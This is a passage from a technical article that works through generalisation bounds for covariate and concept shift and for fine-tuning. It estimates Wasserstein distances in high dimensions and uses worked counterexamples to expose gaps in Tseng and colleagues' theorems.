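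The next step builds a pairing of whole examples in two stages. First draw a pair of inputs from γ\*. Then, for those two inputs, draw a pair of labels from the plan that attains the *W*₁ distance between their label distributions. Taken alone, the source halves of these pairs follow the source distribution exactly, and the target halves follow the target distribution. The difference between target error and source error is therefore the average difference in loss within a pair, which gives

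$$\epsilon_t(h)-\epsilon_s(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{Lip}(h)\,L'\;\mathbb{E}\|x_s-x_t\| + L\;\mathbb{E}\|y_s-y_t\|.$$

The second average is *S*_cpt by construction. The first is at most *S*_cov, because *S*_cov adds a penalty that is never negative.

This bound doesn't need the factor of 2 in Shen and colleagues' bound. One of their two *K*s covered the slope of the labelling rule, whereas *S*_cpt measures the resulting difference in labels directly. In their worst case, the network is 0.5 + 2*x*, the true rule is 0.5 − 2*x*, all source inputs are at 0 and all target inputs are at 0.05. The source error is 0, the covariate term is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, and the paired labels, 0.5 and 0.4, differ by 0.1. The bound is therefore 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which again equals the target error. If the true rule were flat at 0.5, this bound would fall to 0.1, while 2*K*·*W*₁ would stay at 0.2.

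### Why samples look too far apart

The obvious estimate of *S*_cov, the transport distance between the two samples, is far too large in high dimensions. Two random draws from the same 70-dimensional standard normal distribution are typically about √140 ≈ 11.8 apart, and even the closest of several thousand draws to a given draw is several units away. The distance between two samples is therefore large even when the distributions are identical.

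*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) explains how slowly this error shrinks. In *d* dimensions, a ball of radius *r* has volume proportional to *r*^*d*, so balls around *n* sample points can cover most of the distribution only if *r* is at least of the order of *n*^(−1/*d*). If *r* is smaller, a fixed share of the distribution lies outside every ball and has to move at least *r* to reach a sample point. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove that the *W*₁ error for a *d*-dimensional distribution shrinks at exactly the rate *n*^(−1/*d*).

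In 10 dimensions, halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. In 128 dimensions, it takes about 3 × 10³⁸ times as much. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) contrasts this with an ordinary average, which needs only four times as much data in any dimension. But the relevant dimension can be lower than the number of coordinates. In *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, Fournier (2022) points to results in which the rate depends on the dimension of the surface the data lie on. If vectors of 2,048 features all lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the ten-dimensional rate is the better guide.

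Liang (2019), in *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric*, proves that, without smoothness assumptions, no estimator of *W*₁ improves on the naive rate in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. Smooth densities allow a somewhat faster rate, but with one degree of smoothness in 10 dimensions, the best rate is still only about *n*^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as much data.

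### Subtracting the distance within each sample

Chen and Xia's correction uses the fact that two halves of one sample are also too far apart. Split the source sample into halves *S*′ and *S*″ and the target sample into *T*′ and *T*″. The corrected estimate is

$$\widehat{S}_{\text{cov}} = \Big|\tfrac12 W_\beta(S',T')^2+\tfrac12 W_\beta(S'',T'')^2-\tfrac12 W_\beta(S',S'')^2-\tfrac12 W_\beta(T',T'')^2\Big|^{1/2}.$$

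If both distances between source and target halves are 5, and the two halves of each sample are 4 apart, the estimate is √(25 − 16) = 3.

Squared distances work well when the target is the source shifted by a fixed vector *t*. If *x* and *y* are independent draws from the same distribution, the squared distance between *x* and *y* + *t* is ‖*x* − *y*‖² + ‖*t*‖² plus a cross term that averages to zero. Subtracting the within-sample part therefore leaves ‖*t*‖² on average. In Chen and Xia's simulations with standard normal distributions, the naive estimate grew rapidly with dimension although the true distance was zero, while the corrected estimate stayed accurate. The corrected estimate was also accurate in 70 dimensions as they moved one distribution away from the other.

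That last test is a pure shift, the most favourable case. Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, study a similar correction for *W*₂, which averages squared distances and then takes the square root. They prove that subtracting the within-sample part from the squared distance gives an unbiased estimate if the distributions differ only by a shift. If they differ in shape, the estimate can be too low.

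One of their examples has two normal distributions in the plane with the same centre, one with variance 1 in both directions and the other with variances 2 and 1/4. With a single point in each half-sample and β = 0, the squared distance averages 4.25 between the distributions, 4 within the first and 4.5 within the second. Chen and Xia's formula subtracts half of each within-distribution average, which leaves 4.25 − 2 − 2.25 = 0 inside the absolute value on average, although the distributions differ. One point per half is an extreme case, but it shows that the correction can remove real distance along with the bias. The naive estimate is biased upwards, which tends to keep the bound above the true error, but the corrected estimate lacks this protection.

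Sampling noise can also make the difference of squares negative. Papp and Sherlock advise against taking absolute values because a negative result is a useful warning, which Chen and Xia's formula hides.

Chen and Xia prove that the corrected estimate converges. For β = 0, the probability of an error above ε falls exponentially with the sample size, once the sample is large enough. But the lemma they rely on requires a sample size that grows slightly faster than ε^(−(*d*+2)). In 10 dimensions with ε = 0.1, that is more than 10¹² times a constant. The proof also bounds each of the four distances separately, so the evidence that the correction improves on the naive estimate comes only from the simulations.

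### Estimating the mismatch of labels

To estimate the concept shift, Chen and Xia compute the best plan between the two full samples and average the distance between the labels it pairs. They apply no correction here because, they argue, high dimension inflates the distances much more than it distorts the pairing.

That may be right in practice, but their theory barely supports it. They bound the error in the plan by Λ plus a multiple of √(Λ/β), where Λ is the sum of the *W*₁ distances between each distribution and its own sample. Λ shrinks at the same slow rate, *N*^(−1/*d*), and its square root shrinks even more slowly.

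Noisy labels bias the estimate of *S*_cpt upward. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip at every input, in both the source and the target. The label distributions are identical, so *S*_cpt is 0, but two independent flips differ half the time, so the estimate is about 0.5. Chen and Xia bound this bias by the sum of two terms, one for each distribution. Each term is the square root of the lowest squared error that any predictor could reach on that distribution.

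They also measured the bias on simulated data in 10 dimensions, with a true concept shift of 1 and 10,000 points from each distribution. Label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the estimate by 0.04, noise of 0.5 by 0.14, noise of 1 by 0.49, and noise of 5 by 4.73, nearly five times the true shift. The estimate is therefore most useful when the inputs largely determine the labels.

### One full calculation for a softmax classifier

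The last ingredient is Lip(*h*). For a deep network on raw inputs it is hard to compute, but the theorem applies equally to features. If *x* stands for the output of the earlier layers, then *h* is only the final layer, which is usually a linear map followed by a softmax. The softmax turns one score per class into probabilities that sum to 1. Chen and Xia prove that this classifier's exact Lipschitz constant, with Euclidean distance for both inputs and outputs, is

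$$\mathrm{Lip}(h) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\,\max_{i,j}\|w_i-w_j\|,$$

where *w*_i is the row of weights for class *i*.

The formula is easiest to derive for two classes. The probability of the first class is a sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, and the sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4. A unit step along *w*₁ − *w*₂ changes the difference in scores by ‖*w*₁ − *w*₂‖, so at the boundary one probability rises at a rate of ‖*w*₁ − *w*₂‖/4 and the other falls equally fast. The Euclidean norm of the two rates together is √2 times as large, or ‖*w*₁ − *w*₂‖/(2√2). With more classes, the worst case is an input whose probability is split evenly between the two classes whose weights are furthest apart.

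Suppose a three-class layer has rows (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). The distances between rows are 5, 3 and 4, so the constant is 5/(2√2) ≈ 1.77. Let the loss be the Euclidean distance between the vector of probabilities and the correct label, written as a vector with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. Both loss constants are then 1, and two different labels are √2 apart. Suppose the source error is 0.10, the covariate shift in the features is 0.08, and 5% of paired labels differ. Then

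$$\epsilon_t(h) \;\le\; 0.10 + 1.77\times 0.08 + 0.05\times\sqrt2 \;\approx\; 0.10+0.14+0.07 \;=\; 0.31.$$

Each wrong answer has a loss of at least 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so an average target loss of at most 0.31 means that at most 0.31/0.71 ≈ 44% of the answers on the target are wrong. This limit is informative but still high. If the covariate shift were 0.5 instead of 0.08, the bound on the loss would rise to 1.05 and the bound on the share of wrong answers to 149%, which is vacuous.

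The loss and the classifier's Lipschitz constant must use the same measure of change in the probabilities. If that measure is the sum of absolute differences, the constant is half the largest distance between rows, or 2.5 here. Using 1.77 instead would make the covariate term too small by a factor of √2.

### Enzymes, coloured digits and drawings

Chen and Xia first test the bound on the task of predicting the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state, using 9,000 samples from 180 enzyme families in a public contest dataset. They trained a three-layer network with 20 input features on the 60 families with the smallest error in a preliminary training run, and treated each of the other 120 as a separate target, with β set to 0.2. Across the 120 targets, the estimated bound tends to lie slightly above the test error, and concept shift contributes a large part of the bound. In an earlier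 version of the paper, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025), they trained on the largest family alone and tested on the other 179, with similar agreement between the bound and the test error.

The bound is unusually close to the test error for a generalisation bound, but two features of the test weaken this result. Each target is a single family with 50 samples on average, so the corrected distance uses target halves of only about 25 points in 20 dimensions. The same target labels also enter both the bound and the test error, so some of the agreement between them is built in. For example, if source temperatures are all near 50 degrees and a target family's are all near 70, a network that always predicts 50 has a test error of about 20, and the label mismatch is also about 20.

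The other two tests use images. ColoredMNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits in two classes, with colours that shift between domains, and PACS has 9,991 pictures of objects in different styles. Chen and Xia applied the theorem to the features before the last layer (128 for ColoredMNIST and 2,048 for PACS). They trained some networks normally, some with CORAL, which matches covariances, and some with MMD, which matches average features. They saved each network every 100 training steps for ColoredMNIST and every 20 for PACS, and estimated the bound each time.

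On ColoredMNIST, the bound follows test error closely. CORAL and MMD, which reduce covariate shift, tend to have both smaller bounds and lower errors. On PACS, the bound is much looser, though it still moves in the same direction as test error within each run. It may therefore help to choose between checkpoints of one network, but it doesn't give a usable guarantee. Even the shared trend is hard to interpret, because source error is one of the terms in the bound and usually falls during training. A stricter test would check whether the full bound follows test error better than source error alone does.

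The choice of β made little difference to the estimates. On the features of one ColoredMNIST network, raising β from 0.001 to 0.2 increased the estimated concept shift from 1.446 to 1.490 and cut the computing time from 15 seconds to 7. The estimated covariate shift varied by about 1%.

Chen and Xia had to use simulated data to compare the newer bound with Zhao and colleagues', because computing the older bound requires knowing both labelling rules at every input. The inputs were 10-dimensional and normally distributed, and both the true rule and the learner were logistic regressions. The newer bound became the tighter of the two as either the inputs or the rule shifted further. This setting favours the newer bound, because a logistic regression with weight vector *w* has a Lipschitz constant of only ‖*w*‖/4. The true source rule has ‖*w*‖ = 1, so for a learner that recovers it, each unit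 of covariate shift adds 0.25 to the bound. The older bound's divergence can't exceed 1, whereas Lip(*h*)·*S*_cov has no upper limit, so the older bound could easily be tighter for a steep network.

### Diagnosis rather than prediction

Estimating *S*_cpt requires labelled target data, and a developer who has such data can measure the target error directly. With 400 labelled examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the average loss is within 0.07 of the true target error with 95% probability, whatever the dimension. No estimate of the bound is nearly that accurate. Without target labels, the developer can compute the covariate term but has to assume a value for the concept shift, much as earlier bounds required an assumption about λ.

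The bound is more useful for diagnosing why a network failed. A less sensitive classifier or better-aligned features may help if the covariate term dominates, but if the concept term dominates, the developer probably needs to train on target labels. This diagnosis can be wrong, because labels can differ within a pair simply because the inputs are far apart, as in the first section's three-point example. Distance between inputs may explain some of the concept shift between enzyme families.

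After fine-tuning, the developer must estimate some or all of the terms again. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the features stay the same, so *S*_cov and *S*_cpt do too, and the developer needs only the new source error and the new Lip(*h*). If it changes the features, the pairing and the distances between features both change, and the developer must estimate every term again, as Chen and Xia did for each saved network. In either case, the theorem applies to *g* as it would to any other network and does not use the fact that training started from *f*.

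## Fine-tuning the last layers: how the change in the network is tied to the change in the data

Chen and Xia's theorem treats a fine-tuned network like any other. Tseng and colleagues instead use the fact that *g* started as *f*. Their Theorem 3.5 (ICLR 2023) bounds the loss of *g* on the fine-tuning data in terms of how well *f* fitted the source data, the data deviation ε_data, and the Lipschitz constant of the change that fine-tuning made.

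### The theorem and its derivation

Write *E* for the early layers, which stay fixed, and *F* for the last layers. The pretrained network is then *f*(*x*) = *F*(*E*(*x*)), and the fine-tuned network is

$$g(x) = F(E(x)) + \delta F(E(x)).$$

The loss *L*(*g*) is the average squared error of *g* over the *N* fine-tuning examples. The theorem has one condition on the change, Lip(δ*F*) ≤ ε_data, and concludes that

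$$L(g) \;\le\; C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}^2 + \varepsilon_{\text{data}}^2),$$

where ε_pre limits the error of *f* on the source data. The constant *C* depends on Lip(*E*), Lip(*F*) and *R*, the largest norm of any fine-tuning input.

The proof matches each new example (*x̃*, *ỹ*) with its nearest old example (*x*, *y*), as the data deviation does. The error of *g* on the new example then splits into four parts:

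$$g(\tilde x)-\tilde y \;=\; \underbrace{f(x)-y}_{\text{pretraining error}} + \underbrace{y-\tilde y}_{\text{label change}} + \underbrace{f(\tilde x)-f(x)}_{\text{input change}} + \underbrace{\delta F(E(\tilde x))}_{\text{network change}}.$$

This is exact, since *f*(*x*), *y* and their opposites cancel. The proof then bounds the size of each part:

- The pretraining error is at most ε_pre.
- The label change is at most ε_data, because the distance between matched examples includes the distance between their labels.
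- The input change is at most Lip(*F*)·Lip(*E*)·ε_data, because the input moves by at most ε_data.
- The network change is at most Lip(δ*F*)·Lip(*E*)·*R*. This step needs an assumption that the theorem does not state.

The loss squares the error, so the last step has to bound the square of a sum. For any three vectors, ‖*a* + *b* + *c*‖² is at most 3(‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖² + ‖*c*‖²), and for two vectors the factor is 2. Tseng and colleagues treat the input change and the network change together as the third vector and then split it in two, so those parts get a factor of 3 × 2 = 6. The result is

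$$L(g) \le 3\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}^2 + 3\varepsilon_{\text{data}}^2 + 6\,\mathrm{Lip}(E)^2\big(\mathrm{Lip}(\delta F)^2R^2 + \mathrm{Lip}(F)^2\varepsilon_{\text{data}}^2\big).$$

### The condition on the change

The condition Lip(δ*F*) ≤ ε_data enters only now. Of the terms on the right, only the one with Lip(δ*F*)² has no factor of ε_pre² or ε_data². Without a further assumption, it stays the same size however similar the two datasets are. Replacing Lip(δ*F*) with ε_data gives the theorem, with

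$$C = 3 + 6\,\mathrm{Lip}(E)^2\big(R^2+\mathrm{Lip}(F)^2\big).$$

Tseng and colleagues call a Lipschitz constant of about ε_data "one sufficient condition" for a small error, and find it interesting that the analysis relates the change in the network to the similarity of the data. They assume this relation and do not prove that fine-tuning on similar data produces a change with a small Lipschitz constant, so a developer would have to check the condition after training or enforce it during training.

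The constant *C* can be large even for a small network. If the early layers have Lipschitz constant 8, the last layers have constant 2 and *R* is 1, then *C* is 3 + 6 × 64 × 5 = 1,923. With perfect pretraining, the bound is below 1 only if ε_data is below 0.023.

The condition also compares a slope with a distance, so whether it holds can depend on the units. Suppose the old inputs are 0, 0.05 and 0.1 metres, and the network *f*(*x*) = 2*x* fits the old labels exactly. The new inputs are the same, but their labels follow 3*x*. The data deviation is 0.1, the change in the label at 0.1 metres. Perfect fine-tuning adds δ*F*(*x*) = *x*, which has slope 1 and violates the condition. In decimetres, the inputs are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the same change is 0.1*x*, which has slope 0.1. The data deviation is still 0.1, so the condition holds.

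The proof uses the product Lip(δ*F*)·Lip(*E*)·*R*, which is 0.1 in both cases. A condition on this product would therefore make more sense than one on Lip(δ*F*) alone. In the version that Tseng and colleagues submitted for review, they left *R* out of the theorem and assumed that the data had been rescaled to norms of at most 1. This rescaling does not remove the dependence on *R*, because dividing the inputs by *R* multiplies Lip(*E*) by *R*.

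If the two datasets are identical, ε_data is 0 and the condition allows only a constant δ*F*. Further training on the same data therefore violates the condition if it changes any slope, even if pretraining stopped early and more training would have reduced the loss.

### A constant change breaks the theorem

Suppose the new data are identical to the old data and *f* fits them perfectly, so ε_data and ε_pre are both 0 and the theorem gives a bound of 0. Suppose fine-tuning then adds 10 to the output layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to its output. The change δ*F* equals 10 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0 and the condition holds. But every prediction is now off by 10, and the loss is 100. Adding a larger constant can make the loss arbitrarily large.

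The error is in the bound on the network change. A Lipschitz constant limits the difference between two outputs of a function, so the correct inequality is

$$\|\delta F(u)-\delta F(0)\| \le \mathrm{Lip}(\delta F)\,\|u\|.$$

The proof omits δ*F*(0), which is valid only if δ*F*(0) = 0. Similarly, bounding ‖*E*(*x̃*)‖ by Lip(*E*)·*R* assumes that the early layers satisfy *E*(0) = 0. For example, if *E*(*x*) = *x* + 100, δ*F*(*u*) = 0.1*u* and all inputs lie between −1 and 1, the proof bounds the change in the network by 0.1, but the true change is between 9.9 and 10.1.

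Both assumptions hold for ReLU networks without biases. *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Function Spaces* (2026) notes that multiplying the input of such a network by a non-negative number multiplies the output by the same number. Taking that number to be 0 shows that the output at zero is zero. If the layers have no biases before or after fine-tuning, the difference δ*F* between the two versions is also zero at zero. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, use this property to bound the output of a two-layer network. On a region that contains zero, the size of the output is at most the product of the network's steepest slope, the region's diameter and a factor that depends on the number of inputs.

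Most networks have biases, but a developer can rewrite a bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Berner and colleagues point out that extra constant inputs restore the full range of functions that biases allow. In the counterexample, the bias change of 10 would become a weight change of 10. The Lipschitz constant would then also cover changes in the extra input, so Lip(δ*F*) would be at least 10 and the condition would exclude the change.

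A simpler repair keeps the biases and adds an offset. For any reference input *x*₀,

$$\|\delta F(E(\tilde x))\| \le \|\delta F(E(x_0))\| + \mathrm{Lip}(\delta F)\,\mathrm{Lip}(E)\,\|\tilde x-x_0\|.$$

The first term on the right is the change in the network's output at *x*₀, which a developer can measure by running both networks on that input. This version also replaces *R* with a distance from *x*₀, which can be much smaller. If all inputs lie between 100 and 101, *R* can be as large as 101, but no input is more than 0.5 from the midpoint. The theorem then requires both the offset and the slope to be small.

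### When many new examples match one old example

The paper also uses the symbol *L* in two ways. The loss is an average over examples, but Tseng and colleagues call a network well trained when the *sum* of its squared errors is at most ε_pre². The difference matters because several new examples can have the same nearest old example.

Suppose *f* fits 99 of 100 old examples exactly and misses the last by 1, so its squared errors sum to 1 and average 0.01. If the fine-tuning data are 20 copies of the missed example, then ε_data is 0, and leaving the network unchanged gives a loss of 1 on the new data. Using the average in place of ε_pre² would give a bound of 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, which is below the actual loss, whereas the sum gives a valid bound of 3.

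The sum works because it is at least as large as each squared error, and so at least as large as the average squared error over any selection of old examples, with or without repeats. But it grows with the size of the dataset. The source data in the speech experiment had 112,000 segments, so an average squared error of 0.001 per segment would make ε_pre² equal to 112, before multiplication by 3.

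Tseng and colleagues renumber the old examples so that new example *i* matches old example *i*. They state that this loses no generality, but it does if two new examples match the same old one. The proof needs only the average squared error over the matched old examples, counting each one as often as it is matched. A developer who has both datasets can compute this directly. If every old example matched exactly one new example, the ordinary average over the old examples would be enough. The largest single squared error also works. In the example above, it equals the sum of the squared errors, but if all 100 errors were 0.1, it would be 0.01 and the sum would be 1.

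### Steep changes can be tiny

Removing biases or adding an offset prevents a flat change from being too large. The Lipschitz condition also has the opposite fault, because it excludes changes that are steep but harmless. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the bias of one ReLU unit from 0 to −*t*, so that relu(*x*) becomes relu(*x* − *t*). The change is

$$\mathrm{relu}(x-t)-\mathrm{relu}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x\le 0,\\ -x & 0<x<t,\\ -t & x\ge t.\end{cases}$$

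The change never exceeds *t* in size, but its slope between 0 and *t* is −1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 for every positive *t*. With *t* = 0.001 and a data deviation of 0.1, the change violates the condition by a factor of ten, although it moves no output by more than 0.001.

Larger weights can make δ*F* much steeper. In an example from Berner and colleagues with two inputs between −1 and 1, fine-tuning could turn 100·relu(100*x*₁ − 0.0001*x*₂) into 100·relu(100*x*₁) by changing one weight by 0.0001. No output moves by more than 0.01, but δ*F* has a slope of about 10,000 in a thin strip where only one of the two ReLU functions is active. Requiring δ*F* to be zero at zero would not help, because these networks have no biases and so already satisfy that condition.

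Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that some sequence of weights makes a network's output shrink to zero everywhere on a bounded region while its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. This holds for any activation that is Lipschitz but not a straight line, provided the network has at least two layers and at least three units in the first. The weights must also grow without limit, so ordinary training may never produce the extreme cases, although the ReLU unit with a shifted bias needs no large weights.

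*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) and *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) both bound the largest change in a network's output by a constant times the largest change in any weight or bias, for bounded inputs and weights. The size of δ*F* therefore shrinks to zero as the changes in the weights and biases do, but its slope may not shrink to zero.

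The slope of δ*F* can fail to shrink along with its size only if the fine-tuned part contains an activation. When a developer fine-tunes just a final linear layer, Lip(δ*F*) is the spectral norm of the change in the weight matrix, so it shrinks to zero as the weight change does.

Slope is the right quantity for measuring how sensitive the fine-tuned network is to changes in its input. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Lipschitz constant of the fine-tuning difference δ*F* in this way, for language models fine-tuned on English text with scrambled or reversed word order. But the proof of Theorem 3.5 never compares the values of δ*F* at two inputs. It needs δ*F* to be small on the fine-tuning inputs, and it uses the slope only to show this.

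### A bound that uses the size of the change

Using the size directly gives a simpler result. Let *L̃*(*f*) be the loss of the pretrained network on the fine-tuning data, and let *s* be the root-mean-square size of δ*F*(*E*(*x̃*)) over the fine-tuning inputs. The error of *g* on each example is the error of *f* plus the change, so the triangle inequality gives

$$\big|\sqrt{\tilde L(f)} - s\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{L(g)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tilde L(f)} + s.$$

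This bound needs no Lipschitz constant, matching of examples or assumption about biases. Fine-tuning can raise or lower the root-mean-square error by at most *s*.

A small example shows how the two bounds compare. Let *f*(*x*) = 2*x*, and let the source inputs be 0, 0.5 and 1, with labels that *f* fits exactly. The new inputs are 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1, and their labels, given by 2.2*x*, are 0.22, 1.32 and 2.42. There are no early layers, so Lip(*E*) is 1. Lip(*F*) is 2, *R* is 1.1 and ε_pre is 0.

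Each new example is nearest to the old one whose input is 0.1 lower. The last pair is furthest apart, at 0.1 in the input and 0.42 in the label, so

$$\varepsilon_{\text{data}}^2 = 0.1^2 + 0.42^2 = 0.1864,$$

and ε_data is about 0.43. Without fine-tuning, the bound is 3 × 0.1864 + 6 × 4 × 0.1864 ≈ 5.03. The true loss is the average of 0.02², 0.12² and 0.22², or 0.021. Fine-tuning to *g*(*x*) = 2.2*x* adds δ*F*(*x*) = 0.2*x*, which satisfies the condition because 0.2 is less than 0.43. The true loss falls to 0, but the bound rises by 6 × 0.2² × 1.1² ≈ 0.29, to 5.32.

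The table adds three other changes to the same network. In the last row, *f* computes 2*x* for positive inputs as relu(*x*) + relu(*x*), and fine-tuning lowers one of the two biases by 0.001.

| Network after fine-tuning | Lip(δ*F*) | True loss | Bound from slope | Bound from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*x* (no change) | 0 | 0.0211 | 5.03 | 0.0211 |
| 2.2*x* | 0.2 | 0 | 5.32 | 0.0843 |
| 1.8*x* | 0.2 | 0.0843 | 5.32 | 0.0843 |
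| 2*x* + 10 | 0 | 97.6 | 5.03 (false) | 102.9 |
| relu(*x*) + relu(*x* − 0.001) | 1 | 0.0213 | 12.29 | 0.0214 |

The bound from slope fails for the added constant and more than doubles for the tiny bias change. Even where it is correct, it is of little use here, because a network that outputs 0 for every input would have a loss of 2.55, about half the bound for the unchanged network. The theorem's own form replaces Lip(δ*F*) with ε_data, which gives a *C* of 34.26 and an even higher bound of 6.39.

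Most of the excess comes from using one number, ε_data, for both inputs and labels. The inputs moved by 0.1, so the network's output changed by 0.2, but the proof allows for a change of 2 × 0.43 = 0.86. With separate distances for inputs and labels, the bound for the unchanged network would be 3 × 0.42² + 6 × 4 × 0.1² ≈ 0.77. That is still 37 times the true loss, partly because squaring the parts separately discards their signs. On the last example, the label rose by 0.42 and the network's output rose by 0.2, leaving an error of 0.22.

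### Limited harm, but no promised benefit

The networks 2.2*x* and 1.8*x* have the same bound, although the first removes the error and the second quadruples the loss. The theorem covers every δ*F* that satisfies the condition, regardless of how the developer trained *g* or whether the change improves the network.

The explicit bound is also lowest when δ*F* is zero, because Lip(δ*F*) appears only in an added term. Minimising the bound would therefore mean never fine-tuning. Nor can the bound prove that fine-tuning reduced the loss on the new data, because for the unchanged network it is at least the true loss, *L̃*(*f*), and for any fine-tuned network it is no lower.

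Tseng and colleagues say their framework proves that the success of transfer learning "can be guaranteed" under conditions on the data. If pretraining went well and the datasets are close enough, the theorem does guarantee that a network with a small change has a low loss. But the pretrained network already has a low loss under those conditions, so the theorem shows only that a small change does limited harm. Fine-tuning matters most when the pretrained network does badly on the new data, and then the bound must be high as well.

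Tseng and colleagues' account of how fine-tuning helps comes from a separate calculation, which keeps the signs that the bound discards. Let *q* be *ỹ* − *f*(*x̃*), the correction that the pretrained network needs on a new example. The error after fine-tuning is δ*F*(*E*(*x̃*)) − *q*, so the loss is zero if the change equals *q* on every example. For a small shift,

$$q \;\approx\; (\tilde y-y) \;-\; J\,(\tilde x-x) \;+\; (y-f(x)),$$

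where *J* is the matrix of slopes of *f* at *x*. The first term is the change in the label, the second subtracts the part of this change that the old network already predicts, and the third corrects its pretraining error. Tseng and colleagues call this quantity the "transferal residue". The version they submitted for review has the opposite sign on the third term, which makes no difference if pretraining was perfect but would otherwise double the pretraining error instead of removing it.

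In the example, *q* is 0.02, 0.12 and 0.22 for the three new inputs. If the fine-tuned layer is linear, finding the best δ*F* is an ordinary least-squares problem, which has a direct solution. Here the solution is δ*F*(*x*) = 0.2*x*, which reduces the loss to zero.

In *Transfer Learning Analysis of Variational Quantum Circuits*, Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to quantum circuits with adjustable settings. They approximate the effect of a small change in the settings as linear and solve for the best change in one step. They tested this on a one-qubit circuit and two datasets of 2,000 points each. The pretrained circuit classified 81.5% of the source points correctly but only 49.8% of the target points, and the one-step correction raised target accuracy to 77.2%. The improvement came from fitting the correction to labelled target data, which the Lipschitz bound does not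 take into account.

Theorem 3.5 concerns only the loss on the fine-tuning examples, which a developer can measure directly. The error on new examples is harder to know, and Tseng and colleagues address it in a separate theorem.

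## From fine-tuning loss to test error: the trade-off between fit and sensitivity

A low loss on the fine-tuning examples is useful only if it carries over to new ones. Tseng and colleagues connect the two in Theorem 7.1, in the appendix of their final paper:

$$L_{\text{test}}(g) \;\le\; 3\big(1+\mathrm{Lip}(g)^2\big)\,\varepsilon_{\text{test}}^2 + c\,L(g).$$

Here *L*_test(*g*) is the average squared error on the test set, and *L*(*g*) is the same average on the fine-tuning set. The deviation ε_test is the largest distance from any test example to its nearest fine-tuning example, with labels included in the distance. Tseng and colleagues added the theorem after submitting the paper for review, and the submitted version has only the bound on the fine-tuning loss.

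### The proof

Take a test example (*x*′, *y*′) and its nearest fine-tuning example (*x̃*, *ỹ*). The error on the test example splits into three parts:

$$g(x')-y' \;=\; \underbrace{g(x')-g(\tilde x)}_{\text{output change}} + \underbrace{g(\tilde x)-\tilde y}_{\text{fine-tuning error}} + \underbrace{\tilde y-y'}_{\text{label change}}.$$

The output change is at most Lip(*g*)·ε_test, and the label change is at most ε_test. Squaring a sum of three vectors costs a factor of 3, so if *e* is the size of the fine-tuning error, the squared test error is at most

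$$3\,\mathrm{Lip}(g)^2\varepsilon_{\text{test}}^2 + 3e^2 + 3\varepsilon_{\text{test}}^2.$$

This argument avoids the gap in Theorem 3.5, where adding a constant to every output broke the bound. It compares the outputs of *g* at two inputs, and a Lipschitz constant limits how much those outputs can differ for a given distance between the inputs. If fine-tuning adds 10 to every output, the fine-tuning loss rises to about 100 and the bound rises with it.

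The last step averages over the test set. Let *M* be the number of test examples and *N* the number of fine-tuning examples. Let *e*_i be the error on fine-tuning example *i*, and *n*_i the number of test examples that have it as their nearest neighbour. Then

$$L_{\text{test}}(g) \;\le\; 3\big(1+\mathrm{Lip}(g)^2\big)\varepsilon_{\text{test}}^2 + \frac{3}{M}\sum_i n_i\,e_i^2.$$

Tseng and colleagues replace the sum with *c* times the fine-tuning loss, on the unstated assumption that no two test examples share a nearest neighbour. If the two sets are also equal in size, *c* is 3. If up to *n*_max test examples share a neighbour, the proof gives *c* = 3*N*·*n*_max/*M*, where *N* and *M* are the numbers of fine-tuning and test examples. Even when no neighbours are shared, *c* is 30 for 1,000 fine-tuning examples and 100 test examples, because the test examples might all lie next to the worst-fitted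 tenth of the fine-tuning set.

### A hundred test examples beside one bad fit

Suppose *g* fits 99 of 100 fine-tuning examples exactly and misses the last by 1, so the fine-tuning loss is 0.01. Suppose also that Lip(*g*) is 2 and all 100 test examples lie within 0.01 of the missed example. Between the missed example and any test example, the output changes by at most 0.02 and the label by at most 0.01. Every test error is therefore at least 0.97, and the test loss is at least 0.94.

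With *c* = 3, the theorem would give a bound of 3 × 5 × 0.0001 + 0.03 ≈ 0.03, which is below the true loss and therefore false. The correct constant is 3 × 100 × 100/100 = 300, which raises the bound to 3.0. This bound is valid but three times the true loss. With a constant this large, even a small fine-tuning loss gives little assurance.

Keeping the weights *n*_i avoids the inflated constant. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, proves such a bound for classifiers that weights the loss on each training example in proportion to the number of examples nearest to it. Equilbey matches examples by their inputs alone, so a developer can compute the weights from unlabelled inputs.

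That bound also replaces the largest distance with an average, and the same change works in Theorem 7.1. If 99 test examples are 0.01 from their nearest neighbours and one is at distance 1, then ε_test² is 1 but the mean squared distance is about 0.01, so using the mean makes the distance term about a hundred times smaller.

### A guarantee for one test set

With the constant corrected, Theorem 7.1 holds with certainty for any test set, however the developer chose it, and does not require independent samples. But it applies only to that test set. Extending it to the whole target distribution requires a sampling term. If the loss is between 0 and 1, and the *M* test examples are drawn independently from the target distribution and played no part in training, then with probability at least 1 − γ the expected loss is at most the test loss plus √(log(1/γ)/(2*M*)). This term is 0.12 for 100 examples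 and γ = 5%.

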